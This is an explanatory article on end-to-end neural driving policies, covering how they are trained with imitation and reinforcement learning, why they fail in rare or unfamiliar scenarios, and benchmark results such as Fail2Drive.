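# Reinforcement learning for end-to-end autonomous driving: failures in undertrained scenarios and the case for self-improvement

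## What is an end-to-end driving policy, and how is it trained?

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that takes in data from a vehicle's sensors, mostly camera images, and outputs either a path for the vehicle to follow or steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers train it as a whole, on the quality of its driving, instead of building separate programs for perceiving, forecasting and deciding. Most policies first learn by copying recorded human driving. Many are then trained with reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts, usually in a simulator, and is adjusted to favour actions that earn higher scores. Several companies now run this design on public roads. Its best-known weakness is in undertrained scenarios, which are so rare in the training data that the data do little to determine what the policy will do.

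### Separate modules or one network

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the chain of modules that self-driving cars typically ran on for more than two decades. Perception software finds the objects around the car and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction software forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. A planner picks a safe and comfortable path, and a controller turns that path into steering and braking. Engineers can test or replace one module at a time, and when the car does something odd, they have a fair chance of finding the module at fault.

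A modular driving system can lose information when one module passes its output to the next. If the perception module describes a cyclist only as a box with a label and a speed, the planner never learns that she has just looked over her shoulder. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that teams also tune each module for its own measure, such as detection accuracy, which may have little to do with the quality of the final plan. And if the planner runs on hand-written rules, somebody has to write one for every rare situation, and there are endlessly many.

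End-to-end training removes the fixed interfaces between modules. The training procedure measures the error in the final output, traces it back through every layer to the raw pixels, and adjusts all the layers together. If the glance over the shoulder helps to predict good driving, the network can learn to use it. Guan and colleagues count a system as end-to-end if its parts are trained towards the final driving plan, even if it still produces maps or lists of objects along the way. The line between end-to-end and modular design is therefore blurry, which matters when reading companies' claims about their own systems. One drawback of using a single large network is that engineers have a harder time finding out why it drives badly.

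### One camera frame, from pixels to path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 is a useful example because the company released its code and *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines the components of the running system. Alpamayo 1 is a vision-language-action model, which joins a language model that also accepts images to a second network that produces driving actions.

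The driving model takes the four latest images from each of four cameras. Software cuts each image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, uses the example of a 448 by 280 pixel image, which gives 640 squares. The vision network condenses these into 160 tokens. Each token is a list of numbers that the language model can process as it would a piece of a word. The driving model also receives the car's positions over the past 1.6 seconds and a fixed line or two of text instructions.

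The language model then writes a short explanation of a driving decision and its cause, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is stepping onto the crossing. The action network starts from 64 pairs of random numbers, each pair representing the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path during one tenth of a second. In each of ten rounds, it uses the language model's internal record of the images and the explanation to compute a correction to all 64 pairs at once, then adds one tenth of that correction. After the last round, the pairs form a plan for the next 6.4 seconds.

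NVIDIA trained the action network to turn that noise into sensible driving. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the method, which blends the recorded actions *a* with random noise *ε* to get *z* = (1 − *t*)*ε* + *ta*, where *t* is drawn at random between 0 and 1. The network receives this blend and learns to output *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the recorded actions. On the road, each of the ten small corrections follows the direction the network predicts.

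Ordinary geometry converts the acceleration and curvature values into a path. For example, at 10 metres per second, with no acceleration and a curvature of 0.02 per metre (a bend with a radius of 50 metres), the car moves forward one metre and turns 0.02 radians, a little over one degree, every tenth of a second. Sixty-four such steps make a path, and a conventional controller steers the car along it. In NVIDIA's road tests, the whole computation took 99 milliseconds and used no hand-written rules about pedestrians.

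### Imitation and reinforcement

The theory behind the training methods uses five terms. The *state* is the full situation at one moment, including every road user's position, speed and intention, the road surface, and the traffic lights. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the sensors. A child hidden behind a parked van is part of the state but not the observation. An *action* is what the vehicle does next, here a planned path or a control command. The *policy*, written π(*a* | *o*), gives the probability of each action *a* given the observations *o* so far. The *reward* is a number that scores what happened, high for safe progress and very low for a collision.

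These, together with the probability P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) of moving to state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*, make up a partially observable Markov decision process. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a collision five seconds away still counts about 60% as much as an immediate one, so training can favour braking early.

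Imitation learning does not use a reward. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers collect pairs of observations and human actions and train the network to assign high probability to what the human did. Human driving logs are plentiful, no one has to define good driving, and the result tends to feel natural to passengers. But each recording shows only one driver's choice, and other choices might have been as good or better. The policy also doesn't learn what to do after a mistake the human never made, so its own small errors can lead the car into positions that the data do not cover, a problem known as covariate shift. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats imitation as a way to get a policy started, not as the final step.

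Reinforcement learning trains the policy directly on the reward. The policy acts, the situation changes, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The policy can therefore become better than the human examples, and it can learn to recover from errors because it makes them during training and experiences the results. Xu and colleagues list serious drawbacks: a policy may need millions of interactions, trial and error on a public road is unacceptable, and a single number is a crude summary of safety, comfort, legality and progress. Developers therefore mostly use reinforcement learning in simulation, on a policy that can already drive. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the common recipe as imitation to produce a broadly competent driver, followed by reinforcement learning aimed at rare and dangerous cases. This further training of a competent policy is called post-training.

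### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

In a recording, a human driver passes a parked van with a metre to spare, and the policy under test plans a path 20 centimetres closer. In open-loop evaluation, the tester compares the two paths, notes an error of 20 centimetres, and moves on to the next frame, which the camera took from where the human driver was. If the policy repeats the error five times, its average error is still 20 centimetres, which looks acceptable. If the policy were driving, those errors could add up to a metre and the car could hit the van.

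In closed-loop evaluation, the policy's decisions move the car and so change the next camera image. If the car starts one metre from a van and drifts 20 centimetres towards it, the next image shows the van 20 centimetres nearer. A policy that has learned to recover will steer back out, but one that drifts another 20 centimetres at each decision will reach the van by the fifth.

Open-loop scores can also penalize safe driving. If the policy had waited behind the van for an oncoming car to pass, it would have been safe but scored badly, because it would have been far from the recorded path. Guan and colleagues also mention that a model can do well in open-loop tests by relying on the car's current motion and making little use of the cameras. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, where the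 surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the car. Closed-loop testing requires someone to build a simulated world that responds to the car, and the images and drivers in that world may not be much like real ones.

Research commonly uses three test environments, and a good result in one does not mean the same thing as a good result in another. CARLA is a simulator with artificial towns in which a policy drives whole routes among simulated traffic, in closed loop. nuPlan is a planning benchmark built on real driving data, with both open-loop and closed-loop tests. NAVSIM falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. It gives the policy real sensor recordings and scores the planned path for safety, progress and comfort, but the other road users follow their recorded movements whatever the policy does. According to Guan and colleagues, safety-aware scores like NAVSIM's track closed-loop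 results better than distance from the human path does, though some policies still rank differently in closed-loop tests.

### From ALVINN to vision-language-action models

End-to-end driving is older than the modular systems it is now displacing. In 1989 ALVINN, a small neural network built at Carnegie Mellon University, turned images of the road into steering commands. NVIDIA revived the approach in 2016 with a much larger network, trained on human demonstrations, that steered a real car from a front camera, though Nebot and Berrio Perez note that such early systems coped only with fairly simple highway driving. The correct steering at a junction also depends on where the passenger wants to go, which the image doesn't show, so researchers later added a route command such as "turn left" to the input.

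By 2023 researchers had shifted their attention from steering commands to planned paths, which software can check for collisions before the car follows them. UniAD, the landmark network of that year, brought back detection, tracking, mapping and prediction as parts of one network organised around the final plan. The vision-language-action models of 2025 and 2026, such as Alpamayo, add general knowledge from training on language and images, which researchers hope will help where driving examples are lacking. Guan and colleagues are cautious about these models because a model can give a persuasive explanation for an unsafe path. They also observe that imitation learning has dominated throughout this history, with reinforcement learning playing a smaller part.

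### Which vehicles on the road are end-to-end

Outsiders cannot inspect the commercial systems, so the labels rest on what the companies say. Tesla makes the plainest claim. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one neural network. Teslarati reported that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said training signals flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs". *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the release notes for version 15, which reached its first customers in November 2026, still use the term "end-to-end driving network".

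Wayve, a London company that supplies carmakers, also describes its system as end-to-end. Besides turning pixels into steering, the system produces a safety map of the traffic around it and identifies safe paths, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). Nissan plans to put the system in a people-mover van in Japan by March 2028, though Nissan's technology chief still finds it "difficult to peer into".

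Huawei's case is harder to judge. *向自动驾驶进化！华为乾崑智驾ADS 5正式发布* (2026), from the Chinese consumer outlet 天天值得买, reports that at the April 2026 launch of ADS 5, Huawei described a world model in the cloud that trains the policy by reinforcement learning and a second model in the car that maps risk around the vehicle. The same outlet's *华为乾昆 ADS 5 智驾系统发布* (2026) reports that the system merges perception, prediction, planning and control in one end-to-end network, but gives no technical detail to support this.

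Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, rejects a pure end-to-end design. It has moved to fewer and larger learned models, but it combines cameras with lidar (laser ranging), radar and detailed maps, and a separate onboard layer checks every path the main system proposes. "End-to-end models aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale," the company told Reuters. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, and Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, also told Reuters that he would not call either technology safer. Because Waymo uses a mixed system, its crash record is only indirect evidence of how an end-to-end policy would perform by itself.

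These vehicles also differ in who is responsible for driving. Under the levels defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body, a Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road, stays responsible and takes over when necessary. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within its operating domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive. Tesla's *Article 39*, its case to European regulators, points out that the levels describe who has which duty, not how capable the software is. Tesla sells car owners a Level 2 system, and the owner's instructions in its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* state that the system "does not make the vehicle autonomous".

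Customers have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with that system switched on, by Tesla's count, compared with Waymo's 200 million driverless miles. But Tesla's crash figures don't include crashes that an alert owner prevented, so they measure the software and the human together. A driverless fleet running on an end-to-end policy would give more direct evidence, but such fleets are still small. When Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, entered service in Austin in September 2026, the company had 476 robotaxis registered in Texas, according to 钛媒体's *让人类交出方向盘*.

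## Why do learned policies fail in situations they rarely saw in training?

Imitation training minimizes a policy's average error in copying human drivers, and rare situations barely affect that average, which alone would explain many of these failures. The policy's small mistakes also carry the car into positions that no human driver recorded. Networks tend to rely on cues, such as the car's current speed, that predict the right action in ordinary traffic but stop working when something unusual happens. Researchers had described most of these problems by 2020, and in 2026 Xu and colleagues still list covariate shift and the scarcity of critical events among the structural limits of imitation learning.

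### Rare scenes barely change the average error

Imitation training reduces the loss, which is the policy's average difference from the human driver over all recorded moments. Suppose that 300 out of one million recorded moments show a mattress lying in the lane, and that every moment contributes 1 to the total loss. If the policy's error doubles in the mattress scenes, the total rises by only 300. Getting 0.1% better at everything else would lower it by about 1,000. A change that makes ordinary lane-keeping very slightly smoother can therefore lower the loss even if it doubles the error at mattresses.

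Training updates a network using small random batches of data, and most batches contain no rare scenes. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) used batches of 120 moments, so about one batch in 28 would include a mattress.

Equal loss per moment is a simplification, since a policy usually makes larger errors in rare scenes. But even at ten times the usual loss, the mattress scenes would contribute only 0.3% of the total. Engineers can increase that share by multiplying the loss on rare scenes, but this adds no information. At ten frames a second, 300 moments are 30 seconds of driving, perhaps six encounters of five seconds each. A large network can memorise all six and still have no good response to a mattress propped against a barrier. The basic loss also ignores danger, so a path 20 centimetres off counts the same whether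 the space beside the car is empty or has a cyclist in it.

Codevilla and colleagues measured how this affects driving in CARLA. They counted a route as a success if the policy reached its goal in time without a collision. In the town and weather it had trained on, their best policy succeeded on 97% of routes with no traffic and 42% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, the figures were 90% and 24%. The policies also reacted better to cars of common models and colours. When the team compared policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations, the 10-hour policy did best in most conditions. They attribute this to the small simulated town, which had so little variety that the extra hours were mostly repetitive. The result therefore doesn't carry over directly to a company with cars in hundreds of cities.

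In another experiment, the team trained the same network on the same data twelve times, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. For networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, their measure of variation in the success rate was 4% on empty roads and 38% in dense traffic. In one pair of policies that differed only in the seed, one tended to run into the vehicle in front, while the other often stopped for no reason and ran out of time. The demonstrations left much more of the policies' behaviour to chance in dense traffic than on empty roads.

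### How small errors compound

Covariate shift can create a rare situation even on a quiet street, without anything unusual happening outside the car. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much this shift can worsen a policy's performance.

A drive consists of *T* decisions, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as it gets). The policy copies an expert driver, and its error rate *ε* is the share of decisions on which it disagrees with the expert, measured on the expert's own drives.

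Until its first disagreement, the policy is exactly where the expert would have been. So the chance that the first disagreement comes at step *t* is at most *ε*ₜ, the error rate at that step of the expert's drives. From then on the car may be in states the training data never covered, and the error rate puts no limit on what happens there. In the worst case it pays a cost of 1 at that step and at every step left, which makes *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives an expected extra cost of at most

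*ε*₁*T* + *ε*₂(*T* − 1) + … + *ε*_T ≤ *T*(*ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + … + *ε*_T) = *T*²*ε*,

because *ε* is the average of the *T* separate error rates.

Ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second is 100 decisions. With an error rate of 0.001, isolated mistakes would average 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 per drive. The bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10, a hundred times as much. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the average to 0.2 and quadruples the bound to 40.

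A policy can be this bad. Suppose each drive has 100 steps, and the policy gets the first decision wrong on one drive in ten but would otherwise match the expert. Its average error rate is 0.001. If it never recovers from that first mistake, it loses all 100 steps on one drive in ten, an average of 10 steps per drive. If the errors were spread evenly over the drive, the average loss would be about 5 steps.

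The bound is a worst case, though, not a forecast. It assumes that the policy never recovers from an error, while on a real road many small errors do no harm. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that the analysis also applies to a deterministic expert, one who always does the same thing in the same state. Human drivers are not that consistent. The analysis also counts each decision as right or wrong, which suits the choice of whether to brake better than the choice of a steering angle. Finally, a low average error rate doesn't guarantee much in a rare scene. If mattresses make up 0.03% of the data and a policy is wrong 30% of the time when it meets one, those errors add less than 0.0001 to its average error rate.

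*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives a version of the bound that accounts for recovery. If *ε* is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, and *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost is at most *uTε*. On a wide, empty road, an expert corrects a small drift within a few steps, so *u* might be 3 and the bound 0.3. If the car has just turned the wrong way onto a motorway slip road, *u* is much larger. At worst, *u* is about as large as *T*, which makes the bound quadratic in *T* again.

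To get a low error rate in the states that the policy reaches, somebody has to collect training data there. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert drives, and a first policy learns from the recording.
2. The policy drives, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action he or she would have taken.
3. The engineers add these labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
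4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for many rounds and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can make some of the decisions so that a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with states a better policy would never visit.

After enough rounds, a number roughly proportional to *uT*, at least one of the policies is guaranteed to have an extra cost of at most *uTε* plus a constant, where *ε* is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected. The cost then grows in proportion to the length of the drive, provided that *u* stays small. The guarantee also requires an expert who can label any state, a network flexible enough to fit all the labels, and a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally do not have. It also assumes unlimited data in each round. With a few drives per round, the proof needs a number of rounds that grows with the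 square of *T*.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A policy trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because they were all alike and none showed how to recover from the edge. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., a policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from a distance and the data had no examples of Mario standing right next to one.

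Using DAgger on public roads would mean letting an unfinished policy drive into dangerous situations while a person supplied the correct actions. The closest commercial practice is learning from takeovers, in which a human driver intervenes and the company keeps the recording.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

In the examples so far, the policy has too little information about a state, but more information can also make a policy worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imagined networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. It predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the first network learns to brake when the light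 is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, and the network doesn't brake while the light is off. The second network can't use the light, so it has to learn to brake for a pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

Testing on more recordings would not expose the mistake, because the light comes on with the brake in those too. Passive recordings generally cannot establish which causes the other. To find out, someone has to change one of them independently, for example by switching the light on by hand and watching whether the expert brakes.

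de Haan and colleagues cite a comparison from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which one policy saw where its car had recently been and another did not. The policy with the history predicted held-out human driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But when it drove, it covered a little over half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had nearly twice as many collisions, although those counts varied widely. Open-loop evaluation would have picked the worse driver.

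Past observations can harm a policy because they reveal what the driver was just doing, and drivers usually keep doing the same thing. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Suppose a recording has 100 frames of a car braking at a red light, followed by 100 frames of it accelerating when the light turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only at the frame where the light changes. It therefore scores very well on the recording, but on the road it would never start moving from a stop.

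According to Wen and colleagues, the problem arises when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer the previous action from its inputs, as is the case in driving. They tested the idea on six simulated robots by training a small network to predict each next action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, and the more predictable they were, the worse the imitator performed. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. Some other robots never started moving. To fix this, the team trained the policy's internal features so that a second network could learn no more about the previous action from them than the correct next action already reveals.

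When a child runs into the road, the right action is suddenly very different from the one a tenth of a second earlier. Such moments are scarce even in a large dataset, and a copying policy gets them wrong.

Codevilla and colleagues had found the same thing in driving and called it the inertia problem. In their data, a stationary car nearly always stayed stationary in the next frame, so the policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. It would stop at a light and fail to start again. The share of test routes that failed this way rose with the amount of training data. They also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, which made it depend less on the speed reading. This raised the success rate, but some cars still got stuck.

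Sometimes the policy's input doesn't contain the real cause of the expert's action. In CARLA, the expert is usually a program that reads the true positions of all road users from the simulator. It may brake for a pedestrian behind a van when the policy's cameras show only the van. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) gave the expert the positions of only those road users that the policy's sensors could detect, and made it drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain. The same network was then trained on the same amount of data from the changed expert. On routes of about two kilometres, the network's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100, although the expert drove no better. (The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions.) On much shorter routes, the gain was only 1.4 points.

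### Steering towards the target point

Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that merely correlates with the right action. Copying the previous action is one example, and another comes from the route instructions. Many policies in CARLA receive the route as target points, which are map coordinates in the middle of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) examines why these policies seemed to suffer little from covariate shift, completing long routes even though they had learned from fixed recordings with no examples of recovery.

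The team trained two versions of one network, one with target points and one with simple commands such as "turn right". The version with target points completed 84% of its routes on average and never strayed far from them. The version with commands completed 56% and went badly off route nearly once per kilometre. When the researchers forced cars out of their lane, the version with target points planned a path that bent towards the nearest point. The expert's path in the training data had always passed through these points, so the network had learned to steer towards them. Each point brought the car back to the middle of the lane and corrected the accumulated error. The policies therefore relied on an accurate map to recover and had not learned to do so by looking at the road.

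This shortcut is dangerous when the next point is far away or round a bend. Jaeger and colleagues show policies heading straight for a point beyond a turn and crossing into the oncoming lane. In one of these cases, the map of the road that the network produced as a side task was quite accurate. But the network averaged its features over the whole scene before planning, which discarded much of the information about where things were. A planner that could look up features by location cut collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. The team then applied an older remedy for covariate shift, adding training images from a randomly shifted and rotated camera, paired with the correct path back. This cut the rate to 0.10.

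A better view of the scene did not remove the shortcut. Nguyen and colleagues found that a later version of the network still steered hard towards a target point in the next lane regardless of the traffic there, and did the same when the point lay inside an obstacle. If the point was in an odd place, such as behind the car on a roundabout, the planned path could fail completely. This happened in clear weather with little traffic, so poor visibility was not the cause.

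The researchers give two reasons why the network learned the shortcut of steering back to the next route point. A single point gives too little information about a manoeuvre such as a lane change, and the network received it too late to combine it well with the sensor data. Feeding the point in earlier raised the driving score on the long routes from 34.1 to 40.7. Giving the network the previous, current and next points raised it to 42.1. That second gain could be chance, though scores on the short routes also rose. The shortcut had been hiding some of the effects of covariate shift, the mismatch between the situations in training and those the car meets when it drives itself. With the shortcut weakened, the cars left their route more often because they no longer snapped back to the next point.

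*Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), by KE:SAI, a research group that also took part in LEAD, shows how researchers deal with both shortcuts today. The group published the code, data and trained model in November 2026 as py123d_garage. According to the group, most recorded driving is so uneventful that a policy can predict most of the future speed by extending the current speed. A policy that learns to do this brakes too late when the car in front slows down. Target points also offer a shortcut, because following them is easier than interpreting camera images.

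KE:SAI therefore withholds the car's speed and the target points until the network has learned to work without them. In the first of three training stages, the network learns only to perceive, by mapping the road and the objects on it. In the second, it receives the speed and learns to plan a path. It receives the target points only in the last stage, while the perception layers stay frozen. Even then, the software drops each of the three points with a probability of 91%, so three quarters of the examples (0.91³ ≈ 0.75) have no target point and the planner has to keep using the camera. The policy also receives an image from one second earlier, because a single image contains no motion and would leave the speed reading as the only indication of how the scene is changing. This use of history is a little surprising after the warnings about it, but it may do less harm here because the network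 learns to perceive before it has any driver's action to copy.

With the same amount of compute, the staged training worked better than supplying target points from the start. The final policy also outperformed NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator built from recorded drives, though it was trained on about 1,800 hours of data and Alpamayo on 80,000. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute this result to the treatment of shortcuts alone, but it suggests that having far more recordings cannot make up for every other difference.

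### No learned way to stop when unsure

A human driver who can't make sense of what is ahead usually slows down. An imitation-trained policy has little opportunity to learn this because its training recordings contain very few drivers who stopped out of confusion, and the training loss doesn't reward caution for its own sake. The policy outputs a path for all inputs, even unfamiliar ones.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven policies on CARLA routes with obstacles and events that the simulator's standard scenarios lack. In unfamiliar situations, the policies tended to keep following the lane, even where lorries or hay bales blocked the whole road. Some manoeuvres depended on a single familiar object. One policy sometimes steered around a roadworks site, but never did after the researchers removed the main warning sign, even though the rest of the obstruction was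 still visible.

Policies pick up one kind of caution by accident, when they average over possible outcomes. The expert in Jaeger and colleagues' data drove at only four speeds (29, 18, 7 and 0 kilometres an hour), but a network that learned to predict the car's future positions also produced every speed in between. Near a cyclist who might cut in, this averaging slowed the car so that it could stop in time. When the team had a network choose the single most likely speed instead, collisions with vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre. Averaging the four speeds, weighted by the network's confidence in each, reduced the rate to 0.83.

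This only helps if the network's predictions are divided. They are for the cyclist, because the training data include both outcomes. But when there is a strange object in the road, the network may confidently predict that the car will carry on. Averaging is also a bad way to steer. KE:SAI notes that where human drivers go both left and right at a fork, the average path runs between the lanes. Its planner instead learns to choose one of the possible paths, using the same noise-to-path method as Alpamayo 1.

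Engineers could add a rule that stops the car whenever the network is unsure, but they would need a reliable measure of uncertainty in the situations where the network has had the least training. If they set the uncertainty threshold too low, the car would stop when nothing was wrong, much like Codevilla's overcautious policy, and an unnecessary stop on a motorway is dangerous.

### Failures of seeing and failures of deciding

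Suppose two cars hit the same mattress. The first car's network failed to detect it, while the second car's network detected it but planned a path through it. The crashes look identical from outside, but training on more labelled pictures of mattresses would probably help only the first car.

One way to tell whether a failure comes from perception or planning is to test a privileged planner, which receives the true positions of objects from the simulator. Gerstenecker and colleagues included one, PlanT 2.0, and it failed on the blocked roads too. It also stopped avoiding roadworks when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign. Perception errors can't explain these failures, because the planner had the exact position of every object. It had learned to react to familiar arrangements of objects.

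Another way is to look at what the network detects. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, correctly marked a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive at full speed. In other cases, it failed to detect large obstacles that were clearly visible in its lidar data. Perception errors don't always lead to a crash. When the researchers parked cars at unusual angles, the network often marked them at the usual angle but sometimes still steered around them.

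An end-to-end network does not sharply separate perception from planning. A box drawn around a vehicle proves that the information was somewhere in the network, but not that it reached the layers that plan the path. In Jaeger and colleagues' corner-cutting example, it seems to have been lost on the way. A privileged planner gives clearer evidence, although it is a different network with its own learned behavior. PlanT 2.0 establishes that perfect perception would not be enough, because a planner given the correct position of every object can still have learned the wrong response.

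## How much worse do they drive in unfamiliar situations?

The most controlled measurement comes from Fail2Drive, the CARLA benchmark that Gerstenecker and colleagues released in April 2026. On average, seven learned policies succeeded on 63% of routes in familiar situations and 48% in unfamiliar ones. The size of the drop depended heavily on what was unfamiliar. The strongest policies mostly ignored odd objects that were not in their way, as they should, but failed every time a wall blocked the road.

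### One change per pair

Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of short routes, 219 metres long on average, in a large CARLA town with suburbs, industrial areas and countryside. The two routes in a pair follow the same stretch of road, with the same starting positions and traffic. One is an ordinary CARLA route, and the other has a single change, such as a zebra crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. There are 17 classes of change, and the rules forbid training on any of them.

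Without the pairs, a low score on the unfamiliar routes might only mean that those routes had sharper bends or heavier traffic. Traffic alone can matter a great deal, as Codevilla and colleagues found when they moved their best policy from empty roads to crowded ones. Within a pair, the road and traffic are the same, so a consistent difference must come from the change. The team ran every policy three times with different random seeds to reduce the effect of chance.

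Pairing does not fully separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, though. A zebra and a pedestrian require the same response, so that pair tests only whether a policy copes with a new appearance. But a completely blocked road is paired with the same road when empty, and a policy may do worse on the blocked one partly because stopping and waiting is harder than driving straight on.

The success rate is the share of routes the car finishes in time and without an infraction. The team also reports the driving score, *D*, and combines it with the success rate, *S*, in a harmonic mean, 2*DS*/(*D* + *S*), which is low if either is low.

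Across the seven policies, success rates were an average of 15 percentage points lower in unfamiliar situations than on familiar routes, an average relative loss of 22.8%. SimLingo, a vision-language-action policy that uses one camera, fell from 79.3% success to 55.0%. That is a drop of 24.3 percentage points, or 30.6% of its success rate on familiar routes. The same drop more than doubled its failure rate, from 20.7% to 45%.

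Driving scores fell less than success rates. TCP, one policy in the original test, lost 0.8% of its driving score but 19.7% of its success rate. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) criticises Fail2Drive's use of the driving score because it can favour an agent that forces its way past an obstacle. If a collision cuts the score by 40%, for example, a car that hits the obstacle and finishes the route gets 60 points, while a car that stops safely at the halfway point and stays there gets 50.

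### Which changes did the damage

Four policies had a combined score above 70 on the familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and the privileged planner PlanT 2.0. The average drop in their scores varied widely with the kind of change.

| What changes | Example | Average change in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Something irrelevant appears | Roadworks beside the road | −4% |
| A reason to slow down looks different | A zebra crosses instead of a pedestrian | −7% |
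| An obstacle to steer around looks different | A parked car stands at an odd angle | −34% |
| The situation requires new behaviour | Lorries block the whole road | −54% |

The 34% loss may be the most informative figure in the table because the car has to steer around something on both routes in those pairs. Added difficulty is therefore a weaker explanation than it is for the blocked roads. When the obstacle was an object that CARLA does not normally put in the road, the four policies' combined scores were between 11 and 23 out of 100. Many of the new objects came from the same library as CARLA's usual ones, so odd graphics were probably not the main problem.

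The most extreme case was the wall, which blocked the road on five routes and had a life-size picture of a road on four of them. The policies should have stopped and waited 60 seconds for the wall to disappear. Instead, all four fell from a combined score of around 100 to zero, so they must also have failed at the wall without a road on it. SimLingo sometimes planned a path along the road in the picture and correctly identified a vehicle in it. A picture can fool a camera, but TransFuser++ also has lidar, which measures distance and should have registered a flat surface.

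Pedestrians walking along the lane caused nearly as much trouble. SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit someone in 87% of the runs. It often slowed a little, while its text output described a car or cyclist that did not exist.

Policies coped much better when they only had to slow down for something that looked new. HiP-AD was more likely to label animals with visible, human-like legs as pedestrians, so it handled deer and zebras better than pigs and crocodiles. Some of the measured performance loss in this group was fairly harmless. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% when snow or stickers covered part of the sign, but it had recognised the signs and stopped too far from the line.

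Irrelevant objects harmed driving the least, although PlanT 2.0 swerved widely around a mailbox on the centre line, apparently because mailboxes resemble traffic cones in size and position. The 100 unfamiliar routes are spread over 17 classes, about six per class, so the averages for the four groups are more reliable than the figures for any single class.

### Planners that know where everything is

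PlanT 2.0 had the highest score of the learned policies on familiar routes, 86.4. On the unfamiliar routes it scored 64.8, behind TransFuser++ at 67.5. Its score fell by 25.0% even though it is given the true position of every object. We can't tell from this drop how much of a camera-based policy's loss comes from perception.

The researchers also tested a rule-based planner that had access to the true positions. Its score fell from 96.3 to 94.6, a loss of 1.7%. This rules out the explanation that the routes with the blocked roads and the wall were impossible. But the team had extended the planner's rules to cover the new situations, so the result is not evidence that hand-written rules cope better with surprises.

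### Later policies on the same routes

Newer policies score much better on Fail2Drive, but most still lose about a fifth of their success rate. *AutoAgent0* (October 2026) includes results for several of them. TFv6 is the policy from Nguyen and colleagues' LEAD project.

| Policy | Success, familiar | Success, unfamiliar | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
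| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24.2% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21.1% |
| BridgeDrive with *AutoAgent0* | 95.3% | 85.3% | 10.5% |

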